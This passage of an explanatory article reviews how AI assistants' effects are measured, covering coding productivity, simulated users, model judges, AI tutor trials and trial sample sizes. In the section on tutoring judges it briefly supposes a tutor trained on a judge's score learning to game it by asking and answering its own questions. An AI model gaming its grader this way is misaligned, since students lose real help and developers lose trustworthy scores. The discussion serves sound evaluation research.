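*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found that positive effects were common but were stronger in people's perceptions than in objective measures. It counted 187 different indicators of productivity or related outcomes, and a typical study used five of them. Two studies can therefore both report higher productivity without having measured the same thing.

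Activity logs avoid errors of memory, but they may not measure anything useful. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of respondents said AI had increased their productivity, and editor logs showed that typing had increased more among AI users than among non-users. The logs do not confirm the reported productivity gains, because people who type more have not necessarily achieved more, and the programmers had chosen for themselves whether to use AI.

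The amount of finished code is a somewhat better measure. In a July 2026 note listed in METR's *Notas de investigación*, Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents make individual researchers there more than twice as productive. It is sensible that his estimate is well below eight, because MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* and Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) both report that extra code doesn't bring an equal increase in finished software. But his estimate still comes from an economic model rather than from timing the researchers.

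### Comparing two models on one task

If programmers refuse to work without AI, researchers can still compare one AI model with another. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, all participants tried to make the same model-training program run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and allowed eight hours of active work.

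People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The outcome measured was the program's running time, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Participants also couldn't hold back the tasks best suited to AI, because METR chose the task. Counting only active work presumably avoids some confusion over time spent waiting for agents, but it also means that a model can work alone for hours without worsening its result.

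This pilot used a single task, which suits AI unusually well because a model can change the program, time it and try again. The 1.8 figure compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so it would help a company decide whether to upgrade. To find out how much either model helps compared with no AI, METR would need a third group of programmers willing to work for eight hours without it.

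## Can simulated users and model judges replace people?

Trials with people often take too long to keep up with new models. Bean and colleagues collected the medical conversations for their study between August and October 2024 and published the results in February 2026, when much stronger models were available. Paying the 1,298 participants £2.25 each comes to about £2,900, so pay was not the main obstacle.

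A simulated user is a language model that plays the person using the system under test. A model judge is a language model that rates or compares outputs in place of a human reader. Developers can run both on thousands of conversations as soon as a new model is ready. The two need different checks because simulated users stand in for people's behaviour and model judges for their opinions.

### How a simulated user works

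To simulate a user, the evaluator gives a language model a goal, such as answering an exam question or returning a pair of shoes, and often a persona, such as an impatient beginner. The simulated user writes an opening message to the system under test and responds to each reply until it meets its goal or reaches a limit. The simulated user then gives a final answer, or software checks what the conversation achieved, for example whether the shop's records show a refund. After many such conversations, the evaluator calculates a success rate, as in a trial with people.

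Chang and colleagues built a simulated user to imitate the participants in ChatBench, their study of people answering exam questions with a chatbot. They used one prompt to have GPT-4o write the user's first message, and another, which included the conversation so far, to have it either write the next message or choose a final answer. With these prompts alone, the simulator rarely made the mistakes people make and greatly overestimated how well people would do.

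The researchers then trained the simulator further on real conversations about 237 of the questions. It learned to produce what the person had typed next at each point in a conversation and, at the end, to give the answer the person had chosen, right or wrong. It then held ten new conversations about each of the other 159 questions, and the researchers compared its accuracy with that of real users.

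| Method of predicting users' accuracy | Correlation, GPT-4o | Average error, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 20 points | 0.61 | 20 points |
| Simulator with instructions only | 0.41 | 19 points | 0.39 | 23 points |
| Simulator tuned on real conversations | 0.63 | 15 points | 0.65 | 17 points |

Tuning raised the correlation by 0.22 for GPT-4o and 0.26 for Llama. For Llama, though, the tuned simulator's correlation was only 0.04 higher than that of the model's own accuracy (first row), which an evaluator can measure without simulated users or human conversations. The untuned simulator's correlation was lower than that of the model's accuracy, so adding a simulated user does not automatically make a test more realistic.

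Some of the remaining error is due to chance. ChatBench contains about nine real conversations for each question and model. Even with a perfect simulator, the success rates from nine real and ten simulated conversations would differ by an average of about 17 points if 70% of people would succeed on the question, or about 11 points if 90% would. The tuned simulator may therefore be more accurate than it appears. However, it was trained and tested with the same two chatbots, and a developer needs predictions for a new one.

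### Patients who are too much alike

Bean and colleagues also used GPT-4o, this time to play a patient with no medical knowledge. They told it to describe a scenario's symptoms in everyday language without inventing any. It discussed each of the ten scenarios ten times with each of the three chatbots, for a total of 300 conversations.

The simulated patients chose the best course of action 57.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for real users. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for real users. The two groups also mostly struggled with different scenarios, which makes the inflated averages a bigger problem. In scenarios where simulated patients did 10 points better than in others at choosing what to do, real users did only 2 or 3 points better. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated across scenarios. These estimates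 are rough because there were ten scenarios per chatbot, but they are precise enough to rule out a close match.

In 26 of the 30 scenario-chatbot combinations, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never. Real people vary much more, because they notice and mention different things. Ten runs of the same prompt are more like one patient asking ten times than like ten patients, so extra runs make the average more precise but not more realistic. Many participants also overlooked an important symptom, and nothing in the prompt would lead the simulator to do the same.

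### Customers who are too cooperative

A larger comparison is based on τ-bench, a widely used benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from simulated airline and shop customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, reaching 77.8% with some.

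The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers at once, while people often began with a vague request. People complained when things went wrong, whereas simulated customers were more likely to politely try another approach. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns but 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. In a small experiment, instructing the simulator to behave more like the real participants brought some of its habits closer to theirs but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Four models that other researchers had tuned for role-play or human-like behaviour did worse than most of the general-purpose ones. ChatBench's simulator may have improved because its training conversations came from the same task as its test. *Measuring and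 Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks.

The choice of simulator can change a score even when the agent stays the same. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shop tasks. GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who upgraded the simulator between tests could easily mistake the higher score for an improvement in the agent.

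Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people for 18 of the tasks. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. Regression to the mean probably explains part of the rise from 0%, because the researchers had used those same runs to sort the tasks. It doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, since the agent's average across all the shop tasks was above 60%.

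The simulator was also less accurate for some groups than for others. Simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 11.7 points across difficulty levels for US speakers of Standard American English, and by 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% of the time, compared with 50.6%), and a single simulated success rate would hide that difference.

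### Simulated cooks

In a physical task, a simulated user has to act as well as talk. In *Interactive Visual Gym*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a kitchen game in which an AI assistant watches a simulated cook's progress and gives advice. The cook has a recipe and a persona that sets its skill, speed, trust in AI and tolerance of interruptions. The software also makes the cook forget steps or use wrong ingredients at chosen moments, to test whether the assistant notices.

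Forty-five people played the same game with three unnamed assistants. The researchers scored how closely the simulated cooks resembled these people, with higher scores for a closer match. The simulated cooks matched people well on message length (0.89) and on how requests for guidance varied with tolerance of interruptions (0.98). They matched less well on how success varied with skill (0.56). They hardly matched on how often they spoke (0.05), because the simulated cooks talked far more than people did.

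Zheng and colleagues conclude that their simulated users reproduce most human behaviour, which is true if every behaviour counts equally, but some affect the result more than others. A cook who keeps talking gives the assistant more chances to correct a mistake, so a simulator that matches the length of people's messages but not how long they keep talking can give a wrong estimate of how much an assistant helps. The result also depended on which model played the cook. The same assistant got 28.9% of tasks finished in time with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.1% with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2.2% with Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model that may have struggled with the role.

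### How a model judge works

A model judge receives a set of criteria, the output and any background it needs, and returns a score or a choice, often with reasons. In the cooking study, two model judges marked each of the assistant's replies as passing or failing on points such as whether it was factually correct and gave the cook something to act on. They also saw the true state of the kitchen and what the cook did next. Each assistant's quality score was the average of its marks. When participants ranked one assistant above another, the scores put the two in the same order 78.5% of the time. Access to the facts probably helped, since the judges didn't have to guess, for example, whether the pan was on the stove.

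Tutoring is harder to judge because a good tutor often withholds the answer. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of AI tutors, includes a chemistry conversation in which the tutor asks a question beginning "Can you recall" and answers it in the same message. A human marker gave no credit for guidance or for leaving the student something to do, but the model judge gave credit for both. The judge seems to have responded to the question mark and the wording. Its instructions covered how to resolve doubts about leaked answers but not about guidance, which may also have made it more lenient.

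One conversation doesn't establish how common the error is. But if a developer trained a tutor to raise the judge's score, the tutor could learn to do so by asking questions and answering them itself, leaving students to do less of the thinking.

Model judges can be reliable when people share a standard. Salinas et al. (2026) had 16 US law professors compare answers to 40 questions about contracts without knowing whether a colleague or a model had written each one. The professors' preferences were consistent, and a model judge could reliably extend the evaluation to further models. However, the judge predicted professors' opinions of the answers, and the evaluation did not measure how much students learned from them.

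### When users disagree with each other

Opinions about privacy vary much more. In *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) asked 94 people to rate how helpful GPT-5's responses were, and how well they respected privacy, in 90 situations involving private information, such as drafting an email from someone's notes. Five models, acting as judges, answered the same questions.

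The 2025 version of *User Perceptions of Privacy and Helpfulness in LLM Responses to Privacy-Sensitive Scenarios* reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. People agreed with one another at 0.36, and the model judges agreed with one another at 0.78. The judges' agreement doesn't prove they were accurate, because they could make the same mistakes. Some failed to recognise credit card numbers as private, or missed that a post would be public.

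The judges' correlations with the average human rating ranged from 0.24 to 0.68. Each situation's average comes from only about five people, and they disagreed so much that another five might have given a different average. By a rough calculation, even a judge that perfectly predicted the whole population's average rating would reach only about 0.86. Against that ceiling, the best judge was reasonably good at predicting the average opinion, and the worst was poor.

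The average opinion may be the wrong thing to predict. One participant thought an email's contents belonged in a face-to-face conversation, while another found the same email acceptable, so a judge that returns one score cannot match both views. A company that wants to know how many of its users would object needs the spread of opinions, which the judges failed to reproduce.

### Agreeing with ratings and predicting outcomes

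A judge that agrees with human ratings can predict what people will like. Belz's complaint about older automatic scores applies here too, because nobody may have checked the ratings against outcomes. Even that check may not be enough. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with ratings, and the ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with task outcomes. The judge's correlation with outcomes must lie within this range:

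0.8 × 0.3 ± √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.3²)) ≈ 0.24 ± 0.57

The judge's correlation with outcomes could be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.81. Its scores might reflect something useful that raters missed, or they might favour exactly what misleads raters. Only comparing the scores with outcomes can show which is true. In Planorama, for instance, the reward model that best matched people's preferences for maths plans was hardly better than chance at picking the plan that helped.

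The cooking study contains a similar conflict. When Zheng and colleagues accounted for each assistant's reply time, simulated cooks finished 42.7% of tasks in time with Muse Glimmer and 28.4% with GPT-6 Astra. The judges scored the quality of Muse Glimmer's help at 21.2 out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra's at 68.4. A cook might well enjoy working with GPT-6 Astra more but finish fewer tasks in time.

In education, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) found that studies often assess how tutors teach but much less often measure what people learn. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) compared the two by labelling how much of the work an assistant's replies left to students. Adding these labels to students' earlier results and behaviour in the conversations explained only 1 to 2 percentage points more of the variation in exam marks, which was not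 statistically significant. This was a weak test because over 95% of the replies explained or solved the problem, so the teaching varied little.

### What a simulated user must reproduce

A simulator can get the average success rate wrong and still be useful for comparing models, provided that it is wrong by about the same amount for each. The errors described above are unlikely to be so even. Suppose model C asks for missing details and model D answers at once. In this invented example, half of real users leave out something important:

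| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Success when the user gives every detail | 80% | 85% |
| Success when the user leaves something out | 70% | 40% |
| Success with real users, half of whom leave something out | 75% | 62.5% |
| Success with a simulator that gives every detail | 80% | 85% |

The simulator rates D 5 points above C, although C is 12.5 points better with real users. A developer who relied on the simulator would choose the wrong model and might train C to stop asking questions.

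A trustworthy simulator has to leave out the same information that real users leave out, and reject or misunderstand correct advice about as often as they do. It also has to vary as people do, including between groups. Most importantly, it has to reproduce the difference in outcomes when people switch from one model to another, since developers want to predict that difference. Realistic wording is less important and isn't enough to make a simulator trustworthy.

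Zhou and colleagues recommend improving a simulator with one set of human conversations and testing it on another. Developers can then compare many systems in simulation and have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, to check whether the systems rank in the same order. Agreement between several simulators is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since the simulators may all be too cooperative.

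A simulator that passes such a test can become less realistic as models change. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, the simulators' ranking by realism stayed largely the same, which is encouraging. But a later model may ask more questions, make rarer and subtler mistakes or do most of the task itself, and people will adapt to it. A simulator tuned on conversations with GPT-4o has learned how people responded to that model's mistakes, but its training data contains no examples of how they check an hour of unsupervised work.

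The simulator can also change by accident. In one of Zheng and colleagues' experiments, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was playing the cook, went to Gemini 3.8 Flash instead. A small assistant, unchanged between the two tests, succeeded in 33.3% of tasks with the older model as the cook and 64.4% with the newer one. The tests differed in other ways, so the change of cook may not explain the whole increase.

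## Which outcome counts: speed, learning or value

A trial with real users avoids the errors of simulated ones, but researchers still have to choose which outcome to measure. A student who practises maths with a chatbot has a page of solved problems the same day, an exam mark some weeks later and perhaps a skill that lasts for years. The solved problems are a near outcome, meaning that little happens between the model's answer and the result, while the lasting skill is a distant one. A model can improve a near outcome but leave a distant one unchanged or make it worse.

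### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) measured both kinds of outcome among nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. During maths practice, one group had a GPT-4 chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, another had a tutor version that gave hints and withheld the answers, and a control group had no AI. All three groups later took an exam without AI.

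| Help during practice | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Exam result, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower (−0.19 standard deviations) |
| Tutor version | 127% more | About the same (−0.01 standard deviations) |

The figures in standard deviations come from a review by Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. If marks follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.19 standard deviations takes a student from the middle of the group to about the 42nd percentile, where about 42% of students score lower. This is the same result as "17% lower", though it sounds milder.

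The practice scores ranked the two chatbots correctly, since students with the tutor version also did better in the exam. But they were badly misleading about how the chatbots compared with no AI. Both chatbots greatly improved practice scores, while in the exam the tutor version made no difference and the other version lowered scores.

The students didn't notice this. Those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor version thought they had done better in the exam than they had. Like the programmers in METR's first trial, they could not see how they would have done without AI.

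A larger study from China, which Rogelberg (2026) reported for *Fortune*, also measured speed. Among 26,811 school students, adopting AI raised homework scores by 18% and cut the time spent on homework by 30%, but exam results fell by 20%. A company selling homework help could truthfully advertise the gains in homework scores and speed without mentioning the exam results.

Ordinary chatbots don't always harm learning, however. Contractor and Reyes had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, some with AI and some without. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took without help, and the gain was still there a week later. The quality of their essays changed little, so marking only the essays would have missed the benefit. Perhaps the results differ from those in Turkey because a good explanation may be enough to learn new facts,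 while solving equations takes practice that a chatbot can do in the student's place.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors in ordinary teaching, with very different results. The last row of the table shows where each effect would take a student who started at the 50th percentile.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
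| Students | 1,763 in lower secondary school | Middle-school students in remedial maths | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Unit assigned at random | Classrooms | School grades | Instructors |
| Use of the AI | 69% of students reached 12 hours | Typical student sent a message in 17% of exercise sessions that contained a mistake | About 15% of students ever used it |
| Outcome | Maths test from an outside organisation | School district's maths test | Final course grade |
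| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 in about eight weeks | +0.06 to +0.08 in a school year | −0.37 in a semester |
| New percentile | 60th | 52nd to 53rd | 36th |

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, describes a trial in Sierra Leone in which teachers used Gemini's tutoring mode in half of their maths lessons. The teacher introduced a topic, students worked on it in pairs with Gemini, and the class then discussed it. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave a direct solution in 2.1%. An outside organisation scored the tests without knowing which classes had used Gemini, a sensible precaution when a company tests its own product.

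The confidence interval runs from +0.03 to +0.49, so the true benefit could be tiny or very large. Stronger students gained more. The estimated gain was roughly 0.45 for a student who began one standard deviation above average and roughly 0.06 for one who began one standard deviation below.

Google and Fab AI equate the average gain over eight weeks with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. This estimate depends on using typical progress in low- and middle-income countries as the comparison. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study in Arizona where a research organisation equated 0.11 standard deviations with about three months of learning. At that rate, the gain in Sierra Leone would equal about seven months.

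*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year test of Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee schools. Students practised on the website during daily remedial sessions and could ask Khanmigo for hints, but it didn't supply answers. The control grades had their usual remedial lessons, many of which used other practice software.

Nearly all the students (96%) tried Khanmigo at least once, but few used it much. Only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies like "idk". The gains were similar to those that other research links to Khan Academy without AI, so the AI tutor may have added nothing. The gains are also uncertain. The estimate for growth over a school year, with both years combined, is 0.062 with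 a margin of about 0.07 either side, a range that includes zero, although the researchers' more precise analysis by term excludes it.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the website's founder, prefers a figure of 0.14, the estimated gain for a student who takes part for a full year. That is reasonable for a school that can keep students in the sessions. But the figure covers the whole practice program, so it is no better as evidence for the AI tutor.

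In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland to add an AI study assistant to their course websites. When the researchers compared sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. Across all courses they were 0.29 lower, a difference that chance could more easily explain. Students with access also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

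It is hard to see how the assistant could have caused this. If it had harmed only the 15% of students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, enough to take a middling student into the bottom 1%. About 40% of them had only one session. Bartanen (2026), an education professor, argues in the critique *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that such large effects from so little use are not credible. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* also reports that the findings held even for students who had access to the assistant but never used it.

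So either the assistant changed the courses in a way that affected students whether or not they used it, or the two groups of instructors differed from the start. The second explanation is more plausible than the headline result suggests. Grades depend partly on how strictly an instructor marks, and with 15 instructors in each group, a few strict ones could noticeably lower the average. In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), the university's provost said the study had produced no clear findings. The university has delayed a wider release.

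### Why the trials disagree

The most obvious difference is how students came to use the AI. In Sierra Leone it was part of the lesson, and the teacher decided when to use it and what to do with the results. In Tennessee students had to do the practice but could choose whether to ask the tutor for help. In Maryland everything was optional, and most students ignored the assistant.

The AI also behaved differently across the studies. Gemini and Khanmigo mostly asked questions, while only two Maryland instructors had their assistant in tutoring mode at the end of the term. In the other Maryland courses, the assistant answered directly, as the ordinary chatbot did in Turkey. Liu and colleagues found that 73.8% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work.

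The alternatives to the AI also differed. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so there was probably more room for improvement there. Many control students in Tennessee already had good practice software. Students in Maryland could use ChatGPT or another chatbot whether or not their course had an assistant, so the trial tested the effect of adding one more AI tool to those already available.

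Three trials that differ in all these ways cannot show which difference matters most, but a larger trial supports the idea that AI helps more when teachers build it into a course. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and learning improved among 7,200 students. The students' activity on the course websites and their satisfaction did not change. A university that had relied on course evaluations, which are cheap and already available, would have concluded that the tools had no effect.

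### More code than finished software

The time a programmer takes to finish a coding task is an immediate outcome. An employer cares more about whether the company releases better software and whether anyone uses it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share later undone did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code wasn't full of serious faults, but weaker evidence that it was valuable. Developers may have split changes to meet the target, and a harmless feature that nobody wants may stay in the software for years.

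Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. The 180% figure is the largest increase in coding activity they found, so the typical gap between the increases in coding and releases may be smaller.

A gain can shrink in this way even if nobody wastes any effort. Suppose a team's writers spend 30 hours a week writing code, at three hours per change, and its reviewers have 13 hours a week to check it, at one hour per change. AI then lets the writers work 2.8 times as fast. The numbers are invented:

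| Changes per week | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers can produce | 10 | 28 | 180% |
| Reviewers can check | 13 | 13 | 0% |
| Team can finish | 10 | 13 | 30% |

Since the team began using AI, its output has been limited by how fast it can review code rather than how fast it can write it, and the backlog of unreviewed changes grows by 15 every week. A faster model would only make the backlog grow faster. The team writes 180% more code than before and finishes 30% more changes, so the measured gain depends on which of these is counted.

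The team can finish many more changes if its writers also review. Each change now takes about 1.07 hours to write and one hour to check, so 43 hours of work would produce almost 21 finished changes, more than twice as many as before AI. How much of a gain remains therefore depends on whether people can move to the stage that limits output. A trial that ends before a company has reorganised may find only the 30% gain.

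### What eight times as much code might be worth

METR's Thomas Kwa, who based his estimate of researchers' output on Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code, is on the optimistic side of a disagreement about how much of such a gain survives in AI research. He assumes that AI has not sped up anything except coding, and uses a standard formula from economics:

increase in research output = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

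If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the result is 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much research. Kwa's best guess is lower, around 2.5, because AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code.

The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments, which wouldn't be true under a strict bottleneck. If code that used to take an hour to write also required an hour of other work, instant coding would only double researchers' output, and they would have no use for more than twice as much code. Kwa argues that the bottleneck can't be that strict, since they produced eight times as much.

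This reasoning depends on researchers writing code only when it is worth their time. Kwa says this could fail because AI may use more lines to do the same job, people may build things that are barely useful, and coding with AI may be fun. If AI code is 1.83 times as long as human code, a rough figure he takes from METR's first trial, his estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. The assumption would be much less safe at a firm like the one He and colleagues studied, where developers had orders to produce more.

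Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and Anthropic's own estimate sounds much lower than Kwa's. In April 2026 Anthropic said AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. The two estimates may be compatible, because progress also depends on computing power, which faster researchers don't create. Kwa quotes a rough formula by which 2.8 times as much output per researcher would make overall progress only about 1.8 times as fast.

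The eightfold increase is therefore consistent with a large rise in the value of the work, but it is a poor measure of it. It is the only one of these figures that anyone has counted. The other figures come from a model whose most important assumption, that the extra code was worth writing, is disputed.

### Choosing between near and distant outcomes

Researchers often measure near outcomes, such as practice scores and code changes, because software can record them every day and few things other than the AI affect them. A modest trial can therefore measure the effect precisely. For more distant outcomes, the AI's effect is usually smaller and other influences are larger. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people.

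Researchers who measure distant outcomes sometimes also have to assign whole groups instead of individuals. A teacher can't easily give a lesson with Gemini to only half a class, so the Sierra Leone trial assigned whole classrooms. Students in the same classroom share a teacher and influence each other, which makes the estimate less precise. The confidence interval would have been less than half as wide if the researchers could have assigned students individually.

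Even a precise measurement of a distant outcome may be hard to interpret. Downloads depend on advertising, competitors and how much time people have for new software. They can stay flat while existing users get a better product, and they exclude tools a company builds for itself. The download figures are a reason to doubt that AI has made software nearly three times as valuable, but they don't show that the extra work was worthless.

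The best outcome to measure depends on what the person needs to do later. School maths is meant to leave students able to do maths, so their results in an exam without AI matter more than their results in practice with it. Someone who fills in a complicated form once in a lifetime has no reason to learn how, so all that matters is that the form is correct. The choice is harder for programmers, who may always have AI to write their code but still need enough skill to notice when the code is wrong. A trial that measures only speed won't detect a gradual loss of that skill.

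It also matters whose outcomes are measured. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI saved teachers time, but their students felt less motivated and found the classes less interesting. A survey of the teachers alone would have made the AI look like a success.

Finally, distant outcomes take so long to measure that an AI product may change before the results are in. Google replaced the model behind its tutor six weeks into the nine-week trial in Sierra Leone. After the Tennessee trial ended, Khan Academy redesigned Khanmigo to start by itself during practice, because so few students had been asking for help. Schools now have to decide whether to use the redesigned version, but Oreopoulos and Low collected their two years of data on the old one.

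## How to design an evaluation that measures task outcomes

Suppose a government agency is considering a chatbot that would help people complete a benefits form. At present, half of those who start the form submit a correct version within two weeks. The chatbot does well on a benchmark of benefit rules, and staff who read its answers like them, but neither result tells the agency whether more people would complete the form. A randomised trial can. (The figures for this agency are invented.)

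### Name the users and the decision

The agency first has to decide whose results it cares about. "Chatbot users" is too vague, because a first-time claimant and an adviser who completes ten forms a week need different help. Researchers often settle for people who are easy to recruit. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts who had run or were running trials of AI assistance. One had used law students to study legal work because practising lawyers cost too much. The agency could also recruit students cheaply, but it would learn far more from people who are about to claim.

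The agency also needs to state what it will use the result to decide, in this case whether to put the chatbot on its website. That decision determines the smallest effect worth detecting. If the agency wouldn't pay for the chatbot unless completion rose by at least 10 percentage points, it doesn't need a trial large enough to detect a rise of two.

### Choose the outcome and the comparison

The main outcome could be the share of people who submit a correct form within two weeks. Staff would check the forms without knowing who had access to the chatbot. Anyone who drops out should count as not having finished. Otherwise, a chatbot that made struggling people give up would appear to improve the success rate.

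Time is a useful secondary outcome but a poor main one, because people can finish quickly by guessing. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a randomised study of people reproducing the computations in 20 scientific papers. Participants worked faster with AI agents, but the researchers had no correct results to check against, so they couldn't tell whether the faster work was right.

The best comparison depends on the decision:

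| People without the new chatbot get | What the trial would tell the agency |
|---|---|
| The form and nothing else | Whether the chatbot helps at all |
| The help they would normally use, such as a search engine or telephone line | Whether adding the chatbot would improve the present service |
| A one-page guide with the same information | Whether a conversation is worth more than a leaflet |
| A chatbot based on an older model | Whether to pay for the newer model |

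To decide whether to launch the chatbot, the agency should compare a group that uses it with a group that gets the usual help. Both groups should see the same web page, apart from the chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against giving only the AI group a better interface, because a clearer layout could then explain any improvement.

### Assign people at random and publish the plan

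A computer assigns each claimant at random to one of the two groups. If it does this separately for people who have and haven't used chatbots before, both groups will contain a similar mix of the two. For advisers who complete many forms, the agency could randomise the forms instead, as METR did with programming tasks. This takes fewer people, but the results may not apply to anyone else. For example, the study of scientific papers had five participants, who all co-wrote the paper that reported it.

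The agency can also use the trial to test cheaper measures. It can ask claimants how helpful they expect the chatbot to be and, afterwards, how helpful they found it. It can have outside readers rate a sample of the conversations, and run its benchmark and simulated claimants on the same version of the chatbot. It can then check which of these measures predicted the number of correct forms.

Before the first claimant joins, the agency should publish a plan that names the main outcome, the number of people, the reasons for excluding anyone and the method of analysis. This prevents researchers from measuring many outcomes and reporting whichever looks best. With five independent outcomes and the usual 5% threshold for significance, a chatbot with no effect has a 23% chance of appearing to affect at least one.

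The plan should also explain how the chatbot is supposed to help and how it might fail. Claimants might never open it, leave out something important or believe a wrong answer. If the agency logs enough detail to tell these failures apart, it will at least learn what to fix when the results are disappointing.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), based on a pilot study, recommends prioritising measures of how AI changes people's behaviour over a statistical test of whether it helped. That is good advice for a pilot, when researchers don't yet know what will go wrong. But an agency deciding whether to buy a chatbot also needs to know how much it helps.

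### How many people the trial needs

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. When the outcome is a success rate, the usual approximation is:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For a rise from 50% to 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people per group.

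| Rise in completion | People per group, 5% threshold | People per group, 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 90 | 150 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 650 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 2,650 |
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 | 16,600 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the 0.5% significance threshold for new claims about the effects of AI, because early false results can mislead a young field. That makes sense for published research, but if an agency can easily withdraw a disappointing chatbot, the extra certainty may not justify recruiting 70% more participants.

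Even 385 people per group give only a rough estimate. If the trial found a rise of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from 3 to 17. The agency would need more people if it assigned whole benefits offices instead of individuals. If each office had 20 claimants in the trial, and results for claimants at the same office had a correlation of 0.05, the required number would grow by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 750 per group.

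Many trials of AI are much smaller. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had a median of 110 participants. A trial with two groups of 55 would reliably detect a rise from 50% to 75%, but not a much smaller rise.

For an outcome such as time, the smallest difference that a trial can reliably detect is:

(1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation × √(2 / people per group)

Suppose the agency times 30 people in each group on one page of the form, and the times have a standard deviation of 153 seconds. The formula gives about 110 seconds. If the chatbot really saved people 60 seconds, this trial would detect the saving only about a third of the time, so a null result wouldn't show that the chatbot saves no time. A significant result would overstate the saving, because the observed saving would have to be at least 77 seconds to be significant. The groups in *The RealHumanEval*,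 the trial of programming assistants, were about this size, so its null results are weak evidence that a model didn't help.

### A trial of letters to smokers

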